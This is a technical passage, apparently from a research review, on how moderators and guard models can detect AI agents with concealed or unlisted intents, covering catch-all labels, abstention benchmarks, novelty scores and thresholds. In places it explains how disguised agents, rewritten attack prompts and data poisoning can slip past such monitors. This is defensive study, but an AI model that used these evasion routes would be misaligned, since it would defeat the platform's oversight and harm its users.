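For organic contribution in the example, the threshold is −0.32 after one answer, −0.21 after two and −0.17 after three. The tool-call agent's organic score of −0.20 is just above the threshold after two answers and below it after three, so the lead changes between the second and third answers. An intent with a higher prior can lead with a lower score.

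A real hypothesis has to divide a fixed amount of probability among all possible answers, so raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others. A fixed score has no such limit. Bot-Mod's own scores also stop being strict probabilities once it subtracts the base rates and reduces the weight of each answer. A moderator shouldn't read 0.775 as a 77.5% chance that the intent is unlisted unless tests show that agents with that score have unlisted intents about that often.

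An unfamiliar topic can also trigger the threshold, even when the true intent has a label. Bot-Mod's base rates come from communities about subjects such as trading and coding. If answers about recipes were harder to predict under every persona, all five fit scores would fall in a cooking community, and the catch-all would gain even for ordinary advertisers. Testers could check for this by comparing the best fit scores in familiar and new communities.

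The opposite failure is more serious. An agent with an unlisted intent may answer exactly as a genuine participant would. The organic persona then fits its answers well, and the catch-all gets almost no weight. Measuring absolute fit helps only if the agent's answers differ from a genuine participant's.

### An "out of scope" option in a prompt

When a language model chooses a label directly, the catch-all doesn't need a likelihood. Designers add it as an option and describe when to use it. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, report a good result with this method. Their system builds a list of categories from samples of a text collection, and then GPT-5-mini assigns each text to a category or "Out of scope". They tested it on 5,500 requests to a virtual assistant, of which 4,500 belonged to one of 150 intents and 1,000 to none.

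GPT-5-mini correctly rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests. It also wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, a false-positive rate of 2.1%. About 90% of the requests it rejected were out of scope. If only 1% of all requests were out of scope, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 30%.

The prompt told the model to reserve the option for text that was "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". It also described every category, whereas Bot-Mod's opening prompt gives only the names of its labels. The descriptions account for some of the errors as well as the successes:

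- **Stretching a category:** a customer asked for a credit card's cashback rate, and the model chose the category for checking a rewards balance. It put a request to restart a newspaper delivery under "order", which its own explanation called only the "closest" fit.
- **Describing a category too narrowly:** the data set has an intent for blocked bank accounts, but the system's description covered only people asking why an account was blocked. The model followed it and rejected a request to unfreeze one.
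- **Reading a request too literally:** "sorry i missed that" was a request to repeat something, but the model treated it as an apology and rejected it.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the data set. Three messages about losing a school report card had the label for a lost bank card, so "Out of scope" was the better answer.

The newspaper case suggests an easy check for moderators. A model may choose a listed label but include wording in its explanation that shows the label is only the nearest one. Logging the explanation with the label would let a reviewer search for such wording.

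The option's usefulness also depends on the other labels in the list. In another run, the system created categories such as general knowledge and household advice from part of the out-of-scope material. GPT-5-mini then assigned 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests to listed categories, compared with 109 in the first run. Many of those new labels may describe the requests fairly. But if a moderation taxonomy had a similarly broad label, such as "general discussion", a classifier could assign harmful posts to it instead of choosing "none of these".

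The 89% success rate is a poor guide to concealed intents because the people who wrote these requests wanted the assistant to understand them, while a malicious agent on Moltbook wants its post to look like ordinary participation. A model that sees only the post may have good reason to choose "organic contribution", even when "out of scope" is an option.

### How often models reject a list with no right answer

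Recent models reject lists with no correct option more often than GPT-4 did in the tests described earlier, but they still miss many. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, then removed the correct option. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining.

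| Model | Correct with the right option present | Abstained with it removed | Chose a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run with the right option present. The model still often picked a wrong answer when that option was missing, which a lack of knowledge can't easily explain.

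Qwen3-8B's 89% looks encouraging for Bot-Mod, which uses the same model as its moderator, but Kim and Jung could use only about 77% of the model's responses to these altered questions. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, Qwen3-8B abstained 60% of the time and GPT-5-mini 54%.

The instructions mattered more than the stated penalty. When the prompt mentioned only the scoring, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 23.5% of the questions it had reliably solved. Telling it that the list might contain no valid option reduced this to 12.8%. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the same instruction reduced the rate from 31.2% to 9.1%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had little effect on any of the six models tested this way. A moderation prompt should therefore state that the list may be incomplete, and its designers shouldn't expect a warning about heavy penalties to work as well.

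These abstention rates come only from questions with no valid option, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. A moderation system also has to avoid choosing "none of these" when a label fits.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 older models on questions where "None of the above" replaced either the correct answer or a wrong one. When it replaced the correct answer, scores fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. When it replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal, so the models were not choosing it indiscriminately.

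The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model can calculate the answer first and then find that it isn't listed, while in ethics it has to compare the options. Choosing an intent label is more like answering an ethics question, so Kim and Jung's mathematics results probably overstate how well the same models would reject a list of intents when none fits.

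The option's wording also matters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32% when the correct choice read "None of the above", but only 13% when it read "Answer not found". Anyone adding such an option to a moderation prompt should try several wordings.

Tam and colleagues also trained a Llama model of the same size on questions with a "None of the above" option. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The training made the model more likely to choose "None of the above", even when one of the other answers was right.

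Larger models and more reasoning training don't reliably solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no definite answer, lacked essential information or rested on a false premise. Model size made almost no difference, and reasoning training lowered the share of cases in which models rightly abstained by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The models tested are now old, and in Kim and Jung's newer results the larger GPT-5 models abstain somewhat more often than the smallest.

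Bot-Mod could set the catch-all's prior by adding "none of these" to the options in the moderator model's prompt. The model already gives each label a probability based on the post, and it could do the same for the new option. Six labels would share the final tenth of the probability, so each would start with at least 1.7%, and the catch-all could still gain probability during questioning even if the model never chose it. The developers would have to refit the temperature T, and they would need training agents with unlisted intents to do so properly.

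### Training a model on incomplete lists

Developers can train a guard model to notice missing categories instead of relying on a prompt. Yu and colleagues did this with ProGuard, whose mixed results on shortened lists appear in the previous section. They started with a model that reads both text and images, and they sorted about 87,000 examples into 11 broad categories of harm and 28 narrower ones.

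During training, ProGuard's prompt includes a list of categories that changes from one example to the next. Yu and colleagues shuffle the category numbers so the model can't memorise that category 7 means hate speech. They also delete categories at random, and sometimes show only the broad ones. ProGuard has to give the number of the right category if it is still on the list. Otherwise, it has to generate a name of about four words, and the prompt includes an instruction not to "force-fit into an unrelated category".

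ProGuard learns by reinforcement, which means that it produces several answers to each example and training favours those with the highest rewards. For a harmful item, the reward for the category works as follows:

- An answer that is wrong about whether the right category is on the list earns 0.
- An answer that is right about this earns 0.5.
- Choosing the correct listed category, or inventing a good name for a missing one, earns up to 0.5 more.

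Suppose an example contains harassment. If the list has no harassment category, choosing "hate speech" scores 0, even though it is a close match. If harassment is on the list, choosing "hate speech" scores 0.5, but answering "none of these" scores 0. The model therefore can't do well by always choosing a category or by always answering "none of these".

Yu and colleagues judge an invented name by comparing it with a set of synonyms for the deleted category. A separate model turns each phrase into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A name earns a bonus only if the similarity is high enough. When experts chose the better of two names, they agreed with this measure more than 80% of the time for every category.

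ProGuard still names missing categories poorly. On a scale where 100 is the full bonus, the larger version averaged between 6 and 33 on seven test sets. Its names may give a reviewer a useful first hint, but a platform shouldn't add them to its taxonomy without checking them.

Random deletion also makes the task easier than detecting a truly new harm. ProGuard's training data includes many examples of harassment, often with the harassment label present, so the model can learn to recognize harassment before it has to detect that the label is missing. Three of the seven test sets use ProGuard's own list of categories. The other four use outside lists, but most of their categories, such as violence and self-harm, cover harms that ProGuard was trained on. A full label-hiding test, with every example of a harm removed from training, would be stricter.

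### What people do with an "other" box

Some of ProGuard's training text comes from Aegis 2.0, a collection of conversations with language models that people labelled for safety (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*). Annotators chose "Other" if a conversation was harmful but fitted none of the named categories. They then either picked from a list of possible further categories or described the harm in their own words, and explained their choice.

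The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine new categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and unauthorised advice. An "other" box with a text field had revealed harms that the original designers left out. But the new categories contained few examples, and some are vague, such as "Immoral/Unethical", which gives a moderator little more information than "Other" did.

Aegis 2.0 also has a separate label, "Needs Caution", for conversations that annotators can't judge from the context. This was the majority choice for 3,840 of the 29,048 conversations that people labelled. A moderation form needs the same distinction, with separate answers for "I can't tell what this agent wants" and "I can tell, and it isn't on the list", so that each can be counted. The first calls for more questions, while the second may call for a new label.

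It is unclear whether the extra categories made guard models better at detecting harmful content. Ghosh and colleagues trained one model with the nine new categories and another with all nine folded back into "Other". Averaged over four tests of whether content was harmful, the model with the new categories had an F1 of 0.803 and the other had 0.787, which the researchers took as evidence for detailed categories. But after they added examples of AI models refusing harmful requests, the model without the new categories scored higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.808. The better reason to keep the new categories is that they show moderators what kind of harm they are dealing with.

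### When the leftover label grows too large

A leftover category can become so broad that it hides the patterns a platform needs to find. Löwe and Silcock saw this when they ran their system on 18,331 posts from 20 internet newsgroups. The system created a US politics category, which also collected posts that didn't fit more specific subjects such as guns or the Middle East.

One part of the system flagged the category as a catch-all. Another identified three themes in 18 of its posts and split the category by theme. At the next check, the system couldn't reliably distinguish two of the three new categories, so it merged those two. The resulting category held 1,314 posts and was the second largest on the final list. It included arguments about encryption law, casualties in the Gulf War and whether people have a right to a dark night sky. Only a third of its posts came from the newsgroup for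 general politics.

Löwe and Silcock point out that this material was hard to divide because political arguments ran through many of the newsgroups. A platform's leftover posts may be just as mixed. But a moderator who saw only the label "US politics, law, and policy commentary" would not know that encryption was one of the subjects.

Bot-Mod's spam label carries a similar risk. Its definition covers both repeated advertising and material unrelated to the community, so it is partly a category for whatever doesn't belong. An agent that floods a cooking forum with malicious code could get the same label as one that posts the same discount every hour. Adding a "none of these" label without a description would create a second category of this kind. If moderators or models briefly describe each item they give that label, the platform can later search for recurring descriptions.

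## Scoring how unfamiliar an item is

A "none of these" answer works only if the classifier, or the person filling in the form, notices that no label fits. Designers can also measure fit separately with a novelty score, which measures how much an item differs from the known classes or the training data. A system can score every item and send the highest-scoring ones to a person, whatever label the classifier chose. Researchers first developed these scores for image recognition, then used them in customer-service chatbots and more recently in guard models.

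### Open-set recognition

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first stated the problem formally in a computer vision paper, *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They observed that almost all tests of image classifiers used only classes also found in the training data. In open-set recognition, the test also contains unknown classes, and the classifier has to reject items from those classes.

Ordinary classifiers can't score how unfamiliar an item is. A simple classifier represents each item as a point whose coordinates describe its features, then draws a straight line between two classes and labels everything on each side, however far away it lies. In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, a classifier trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs labels a raccoon "dog" because the raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the line.

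They call the region far from any training item open space, and they define the risk of claiming it as a ratio:

open-space risk = open space given the label ÷ all space given the label

Suppose the training examples of promotion fill a circle of radius 1, inside a larger circle of radius 10 that contains everything we want to consider. If the classifier's boundary is a straight line beside the small circle, roughly half of the large circle gets the promotion label, an area of about 160. Only about 3 of that is near the training examples, so the open-space risk is 98%. If the boundary were a circle of radius 1.2, the risk would be 31%. Text classifiers describe an item with hundreds of numbers instead of two, so practically all the space they label is open.

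A classifier that must give every point one of its labels has to divide all the open space among them. Moving the lines transfers open space from one label to another but never leaves any unclaimed. Scheirer and colleagues therefore train a classifier to minimise a combination of two quantities:

open-set risk = open-space risk + λ × error on the training data

The constant λ sets the balance between them. Their own classifier adds a second plane on the far side of the class, so the label covers only the slab between the two planes instead of everything beyond the first.

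They also measure how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + classes to recognise))

If Bot-Mod's list had five intents and the network had five more, the openness would be 1 − √(10 ÷ 15), or 18%. Nobody knows how many unlisted intents a real network has, so a moderator can compute openness only for an artificial test.

### Why low confidence is a poor sign of an unlisted intent

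The simplest novelty score uses the classifier's own confidence. A neural network gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

The system rejects an item if its highest class probability is below a cut-off. This assumes that an item from an unknown class will get a low probability for every known class. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) found that this is true of only a small fraction of unknown inputs. One image constructed to score highly as a hammerhead shark got a probability of 0.98 for that class, although people would not recognise it as one.

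The reverse error is also common. An item can have a listed intent and still leave the classifier undecided between two labels. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, notes that uncertain items are not always unknown and that a classifier can be confident about items that are.

Bot-Mod's published results show that low confidence would be a poor sign of an unlisted intent. Every test item had an intent on the list, but only about a fifth reached 98% confidence. A rule that treated anything below 98% as unlisted would have wrongly rejected the other four fifths. It would also have accepted the tool-call agent, whose posterior for organic contribution reached 0.992.

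### An example in two dimensions

Suppose two features describe each post, and a classifier has labels for two equally common intents, promotion and elicitation. Promotion posts centre on (2, 0) and elicitation posts on (−2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. For a post at (x, y), the classifier gives promotion a logit of 2x and elicitation a logit of −2x, which produces the correct probabilities for these two intents. The table shows the results for five posts, including energy, another score computed from the logits.

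| Post | Position | Highest class probability | Energy | Distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical promotion | (2.5, 0.5) | over 0.9999 | −5.0 | 0.7 |
| Promotion that resembles elicitation | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.60 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlisted intent, far from both | (8, 8) | over 0.9999 | −16.0 | 10.0 |
| Unlisted intent, far away but midway between them | (0, 10) | 0.50 | −0.7 | 10.2 |
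| Unlisted intent that resembles promotion | (1.8, 0.4) | 0.999 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

A rule that rejects posts whose highest probability is below 0.70 would reject the second post, which is ordinary promotion, and accept the third, which is nothing like the training data. It would reject the fourth only because that post lies on the dividing line.

Distance works better. About 99% of genuine posts lie within 3.03 of their own centre, so a cut-off there accepts the first two posts and rejects the third and fourth. But the fifth post passes on every score in the table, because its features resemble those of ordinary promotion.

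### The main scores and what they assume

Energy uses the same logits as the class probabilities but doesn't rescale them:

energy = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

High energy is supposed to mean that no class has a strong logit. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so energy keeps information that is lost when rescaling the logits into probabilities. The unscaled sum in Bot-Mod's update also keeps information that rescaling would remove.

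The energy score is useful only if the size of the logits reflects how familiar an item is. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards a classifier for correct probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. In the two-dimensional example, the far-off post at (8, 8) has the lowest energy of all, so the score ranks it as the most familiar. If each logit were instead minus half the squared distance to its centre, the probabilities would be the same, but that post would have the highest energy of the first three posts, at about 50.

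Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds a measure of distance to the classifier. For each class, they average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly. They then take the examples furthest from this average and fit a Weibull curve, a standard distribution for extreme values. For a new item at distance d, the curve gives the probability w that the item is an outlier:

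w = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) ÷ λ)^κ)

The fitted constants τ, λ and κ set the curve's starting point, scale and shape. OpenMax lowers the logits of the leading classes according to their outlier probabilities and transfers the removed amount to an "unknown" class. It reduced the false hammerhead's probability from 0.98 to 0.00. OpenMax could still classify an unfamiliar species of shark as a known one, because the two would activate much the same classes, so Bendale and Boult also keep a confidence cut-off.

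The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item's features f are from a class average μ, adjusted for how widely the class spreads in each direction:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures the spread. If a class has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an item 3 units from the average scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 6 if it lies in the second. The score assumes that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If a class is made of two separate clouds, its average falls in the empty space between them, and an unknown item there would look typical.

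Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training items, but they need enough examples of every listed intent in enough settings. An advertiser's post in a cooking community may score as novel if all the training examples come from trading forums, even though "subtle promotion" is still the correct label.

**Learned boundaries replace a single cut-off with a closed region around each intent.** Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use a small language model to turn each message into a list of 384 numbers, known as an embedding. They divide each intent's examples into two clusters and give each cluster a radius:

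r = mean distance to the cluster's centre + λ × standard deviation of those distances

The system rejects a message that lies outside every cluster's radius. The choice of λ strongly affects how many of a cluster's own examples fall outside its radius. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 on one collection. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 31% of a cluster's examples would fall outside at that setting, compared with about 16% at λ = 1.

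*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an ellipsoid as the boundary for each intent. An item x is inside if ‖A(x − c)‖ ≤ Δ, where c is the centre, Δ is the average distance of the training examples from c, and A is a matrix learned in training. Training expands the boundary to include known examples and shrinks it away from artificial unknowns, which the researchers make by mixing examples of different intents. The method assumes that real unknowns will fall in similar places.

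They also tested plain spheres of various sizes on 150 intents. The best sphere covered 97.5% of an intent's training examples when three quarters of the intents were hidden, and all of the examples when only a quarter were hidden. A good boundary therefore depends on how common unlisted intents are, which you can't tell from the training data.

A likelihood ratio compares two models of the text itself:

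likelihood ratio = P(text under a model of familiar items) ÷ P(text under a background model)

A low ratio suggests that the item is unfamiliar. The background model corrects for text that is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to intent, such as length or rare chemical names. If the familiar model gives a chemistry post a log-probability of −200 and the background model gives it −230, the ratio is exp(30), so the post counts as familiar even though its raw probability is tiny. This correction works only if the background model captures everything irrelevant to intent and nothing relevant to it.

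### Results on out-of-scope intent benchmarks

Researchers who build chatbots call a request with no matching intent "out of scope". Two widely used collections of requests are CLINC150, which has 150 intents from 10 subject areas, and BANKING77, which has 77 intents from a bank's customers. The usual test is a label-hiding test on harmless requests, in which researchers hide a random share of the intents during training and put them back for testing.

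Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (*DROID*, 2025) and Xu and colleagues report separate scores for known and unknown intents. Each cell below gives the average F1 across known intents, then the F1 for recognising unknown ones, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The nearest-neighbour method trains its features to bring similar messages together, then rejects messages in sparsely populated regions. The sphere method learns one radius for each intent.

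| Collection and share of intents hidden | Highest probability | Nearest neighbours | One sphere per intent | Xu and colleagues | Rashwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 75% | 51.0 / 59.3 | 78.9 / 93.6 | 77.9 / 92.4 | 71.8 / 95.0 | 94.0 / 98.6 |
| CLINC150, 50% | 72.8 / 63.7 | 83.3 / 87.9 | 85.1 / 88.6 | 80.0 / 92.0 | 93.8 / 96.5 |
| CLINC150, 25% | 83.7 / 63.9 | 86.1 / 82.1 | 89.0 / 84.9 | 66.3 / 87.1 | 93.2 / 92.5 |
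| BANKING77, 75% | 50.5 / 39.4 | 65.5 / 79.3 | 70.9 / 85.1 | 75.8 / 94.0 | 85.0 / 96.6 |
| BANKING77, 50% | 73.2 / 46.3 | 75.2 / 67.2 | 81.4 / 79.4 | 74.9 / 88.2 | 87.9 / 94.4 |
| BANKING77, 25% | 85.0 / 46.1 | 81.8 / 51.4 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 70.3 / 86.5 | 89.1 / 91.2 |

The highest-probability method never scores above 64 on unknown intents, even when it handles known ones well. With a quarter of the CLINC150 intents hidden, Xu and colleagues' method recognises unknown intents better than the sphere method but scores 23 points lower on known ones. The method's tight boundaries are a likely cause, although Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the separate models that name the intent.

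Rashwan and colleagues get the best results, although their final test is only a cut-off of 0.70 on the highest class probability. Their advantage comes from the training. They combine two language models to represent each message, then train a classifier with an extra "unknown" class, using general-knowledge questions and artificial mixtures of known intents as examples of that class. A good representation of the text may matter more than the scoring formula. In a separate BANKING77 test with 75% of intents hidden, replacing one language model with a version that had not been adapted to chatbot requests lowered the score for known intents from 90.8 to 65.6 and the score for unknown intents from 95.6 to 89.8.

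These columns aren't a fair comparison, however, because Rashwan and colleagues add 1,200 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests to every test set, including BANKING77's. Most of those requests have nothing to do with banking, so they should be easier to reject than a hidden banking intent. They also raise the score for unknowns that a system would get by rejecting everything, from about 40 to 63 when a quarter of the banking intents are hidden. The older methods' scores in the table match to two decimal places in both papers, although the papers divide the data differently, so the researchers probably carried those scores over from earlier work.

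Scores for unknown intents also tend to fall as researchers hide fewer intents, partly because rejection is then the right answer less often. On CLINC150 with the extra requests, rejecting everything would score 89 when three quarters of the intents are hidden and 58 when a quarter are. With three quarters hidden, the highest-probability score does worse than rejecting everything.

Specialised scores still outperform general-purpose language models in these tests, although the models tested are old. Zou and colleagues let the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answer "unknown" if no banking intent fitted. With 75% of the intents hidden, its F1 across all classes was 38.0, compared with 77.8 for their ellipsoid method.

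### Concealment, malice and ordinary conversation

The customers in these benchmarks want the system to understand them, and no adversaries disguise their intent. A score of 95 on CLINC150 is therefore not evidence that a system would notice a disguised intent.

Hiding intents at random also selects ordinary ones, whereas a malicious operator can deliberately choose an intent that the system misses. When a chatbot rejects a request as unfamiliar, it can ask the customer to rephrase it, but a moderation system still has to decide whether to leave an unfamiliar post up.

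Performance falls on messages from real conversations even when users aren't malicious. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested 6,492 messages from users of a commercial dialogue system. Their system uses a novelty score to choose which messages a language model should recheck. When the language model checked every message, fine-tuning raised its recall of out-of-scope messages from 40% to 70%, but precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the messages it rejected were in scope. These results don't measure how well the novelty score works, because it wasn't used to choose messages in that comparison.

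Conversations with several speakers can be harder still. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) used dialogue from television shows, with 30 listed intents and a defined out-of-scope option. The F1 for recognising out-of-scope lines was 11.6 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 35.1 for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. People who had seen ten examples scored only 62.8, so part of the difficulty is that several labels overlap.

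### AdaptiveGuard and the difference between form and content

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a novelty score to a guard model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the nearer of the two class averages. If the distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it to update the model.

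In their test, the detector had an F1 of 96.1, with recall of 95.5% and precision of 96.8%. Energy and likelihood ratios did worse at every cut-off the researchers tried. But the test measured only sensitivity to new form, because all 1,050 unfamiliar prompts were known harms that the researchers had rewritten with ten attack techniques, such as encoding the text or translating it into Zulu.

The detector was also trained on 17,176 other attack prompts, which taught it to separate attacks from ordinary text. Yang and colleagues limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters. Many attack templates are much longer, so the detector could have caught some of them by length alone. Even so, the reported precision implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts, more than three times the 1% that a 99th-percentile cut-off suggests. New ordinary items tend to score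 as more unfamiliar than the items used to set the cut-off.

Ming and colleagues at Sangfor then tested AdaptiveGuard on their six production threats. The table shows its F1 score for judging harmful versus harmless after it had a chance to adapt.

| Threat | What is new | Did the detector fire? | F1 after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Form | Yes | 93.59 |
| Role-play requests | Form | Yes | 94.49 |
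| Requests in mathematical notation | Form | Yes | 92.52 |
| Gambling facilitation | Content | Yes | 86.35 |
| Territorial-sovereignty misinformation | Content | No | 18.80 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | Content | No | 70.05 |

The detector found nothing unusual in the last two threats, so AdaptiveGuard never updated itself. Both scores are lower than a system would get by flagging every item. Ming and colleagues conclude that a detector that looks for unusual form can't find harms written in ordinary language.

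Gambling complicates that conclusion because it is also new content in ordinary wording, yet the detector flagged it. Ming and colleagues don't explain the difference. The reason may be that questions about dice games and staking systems use a distinctive vocabulary, while the question about hot pot in Chongqing consists of everyday words and one false premise. AdaptiveGuard averages its features over all the words in a prompt, so a single altered fact may barely change the result.

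The higher scores also overstate what AdaptiveGuard would have achieved alone. On the four threats it detected, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples as unfamiliar, but Ming and colleagues updated it on the whole batch to show its best possible performance. A deployed version would have had to learn from only the examples it flagged.

### Sangfor's nearest-neighbour score

Ming and colleagues designed their own score to respond to meaning instead of form. They use an embedding model called BGE-M3, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For each conversation x, they find the ten nearest training items and compute:

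novelty score = (1 ÷ 10) × Σ (1 − cosine similarity between x and each neighbour)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If a conversation's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours is 0.62, its score is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

The researchers score every training item against the rest of the training data and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those scores. They recalculate it whenever they add training data, so a category stops looking unfamiliar once the guard model has learned it. People review the unfamiliar conversations in groups and decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

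Ming and colleagues report no separate recall, precision or false-positive rate for this detector. Their system's F1 of 98.98 on territorial sovereignty shows how well the guard model learned after somebody had identified the threat and supplied examples. Customers find most gaps of this kind, and it is unknown how many threats the score found first.

Sangfor could easily run a separate test by computing the original score on the three new-content test sets and on a random sample of ordinary traffic, then reporting how much of each falls above the cut-off. Outsiders can download the test sets, but they would also need Sangfor's training data to compute the same distances.

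Results will probably be mixed because an embedding mostly captures a text's subject, and harmful and harmless items in these categories share their subjects. The dangerous advice to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak would probably have a similar embedding to sound advice to open the windows. If the training data already included safety advice about gas leaks, the dangerous version could have ten close neighbours and a low score. If it didn't, both versions could score high. People can use the score to find unfamiliar subjects to examine, but not to determine which items are harmful.

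### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier's confidence and features were not designed to identify unknown classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what distinguishes the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains a feature that usually separates them. Scores based on uncertainty or distance measure how hard an item is to classify or how far it is from the training data, neither of which is the same as belonging to an unknown class. The paper also argues that larger models and training on sample outliers don't remove this mismatch.

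The argument applies to intent labels. Features that separate promotion from elicitation may not capture whether a setup tip deletes files. If they don't, sabotage and honest advice could have almost identical features, and no formula applied to those features could separate them.

One reply is to use features that don't come from the classifier. Xu and colleagues use an embedding model built for comparing sentences and never train it on the intents, yet their method scores high on unknowns in both CLINC150 and BANKING77. The type of model matters, though. Llama 3 was built for generating text, and when Zou and colleagues took features from an unmodified copy, their ellipsoids scored only 24.8 on BANKING77 with 75% of intents hidden, compared with 73.8 after they fine-tuned the model on the known intents.

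Even with better features, an item's distance from known examples doesn't prove that its intent is unlisted. A cooking post is far from a collection of trading posts whether its author is an honest participant, an advertiser or a saboteur. The practical response is to use a high score only to send the item to a human reviewer. A harmless but unusual post then takes some time to review, but it isn't assumed to have an unlisted intent.

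### Detecting missing familiarity instead of novelty

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on a classifier's logits succeed by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A picture that contains both a known object and an unknown one should therefore score as familiar, because the known object supplies the expected features.

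Concealment works the same way in text. A coding post with nine sound instructions and one destructive command shares most of its features with an ordinary one. The hypothesis could also explain why AdaptiveGuard did not flag the hot pot question, although Ming and colleagues did not test this.

Moderators could score each sentence or command separately and keep the highest score. This makes it harder for familiar material to dilute an unfamiliar part, but it causes more false alarms. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless post with 20 sentences has an 18% chance of at least one. This method also fails when each part is ordinary and only the combination is harmful.

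Dietterich and Guyer's explanation concerns scores from trained classifiers. It applies less to a nearest-neighbour score on general embeddings, since that score doesn't depend on the features that separate the listed classes. But an embedding of a whole post combines all its parts, so a short harmful passage can still have little effect on the score.

### Limits on what any detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) study whether a detector trained only on known classes can be reliable for unknown ones. They prove that in several settings no algorithm can guarantee this. One obstacle is overlap between known and unknown items.

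A simple inequality shows why overlap matters. Let D be the largest difference between the probability that an unlisted item falls in some region of the feature space and the probability that a listed item does. For any score and any cut-off:

recall of unlisted items − false-positive rate ≤ D

If listed and unlisted items look identical, D is zero, and a detector can raise its recall only by rejecting an equal share of listed items. If D is 0.30 and the platform tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 31%. A better formula can approach this limit but not exceed it, because the limit depends on the features, not the detector.

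The impossibility results don't rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, and note that some assumptions behind their negative results may not hold in practice. The benchmark results are consistent with this, since many hidden intents in CLINC150 are easy to tell apart from the listed ones.

An adversary can make those conditions worse. If they know roughly what a platform treats as familiar, they can keep a post's subject and style within that range, which reduces D. If the platform automatically adds unreviewed posts to its reference data, repeating a harmful pattern can also make it look familiar. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation in their process partly to prevent this poisoning.

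Platforms can increase D by collecting evidence that is harder to imitate than a post. Bot-Mod's questions already do this for listed intents. A saboteur may write a convincing setup tip but still give unusual answers when a moderator asks why it recommended a particular command. Al-Lawati and colleagues could test this by hiding one intent at a time and computing one nearest-neighbour score for the agents' posts and another for their saved answers. If the answers separate the hidden intent better at the same false-positive rate, the extra questions are worth asking.

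## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens to rejected items

A novelty score ranks posts by how unfamiliar they look, but the platform still has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with the posts above it. Researchers say that a classifier "rejects" a post when it assigns no label, which isn't the same as removing the post. The platform can still publish a rejected post, limit its audience or question its author, and the right threshold depends on the downsides of each response.

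### Chow's rule

The classic rule for declining to classify comes from C. K. Chow, whose best-known paper on it is *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label costs E, declining costs R and a correct label costs nothing. If the most probable label has probability p, using it costs (1 − p) × E on average. Declining is cheaper when R is less than that, so the classifier should decline when:

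p < 1 − R ÷ E

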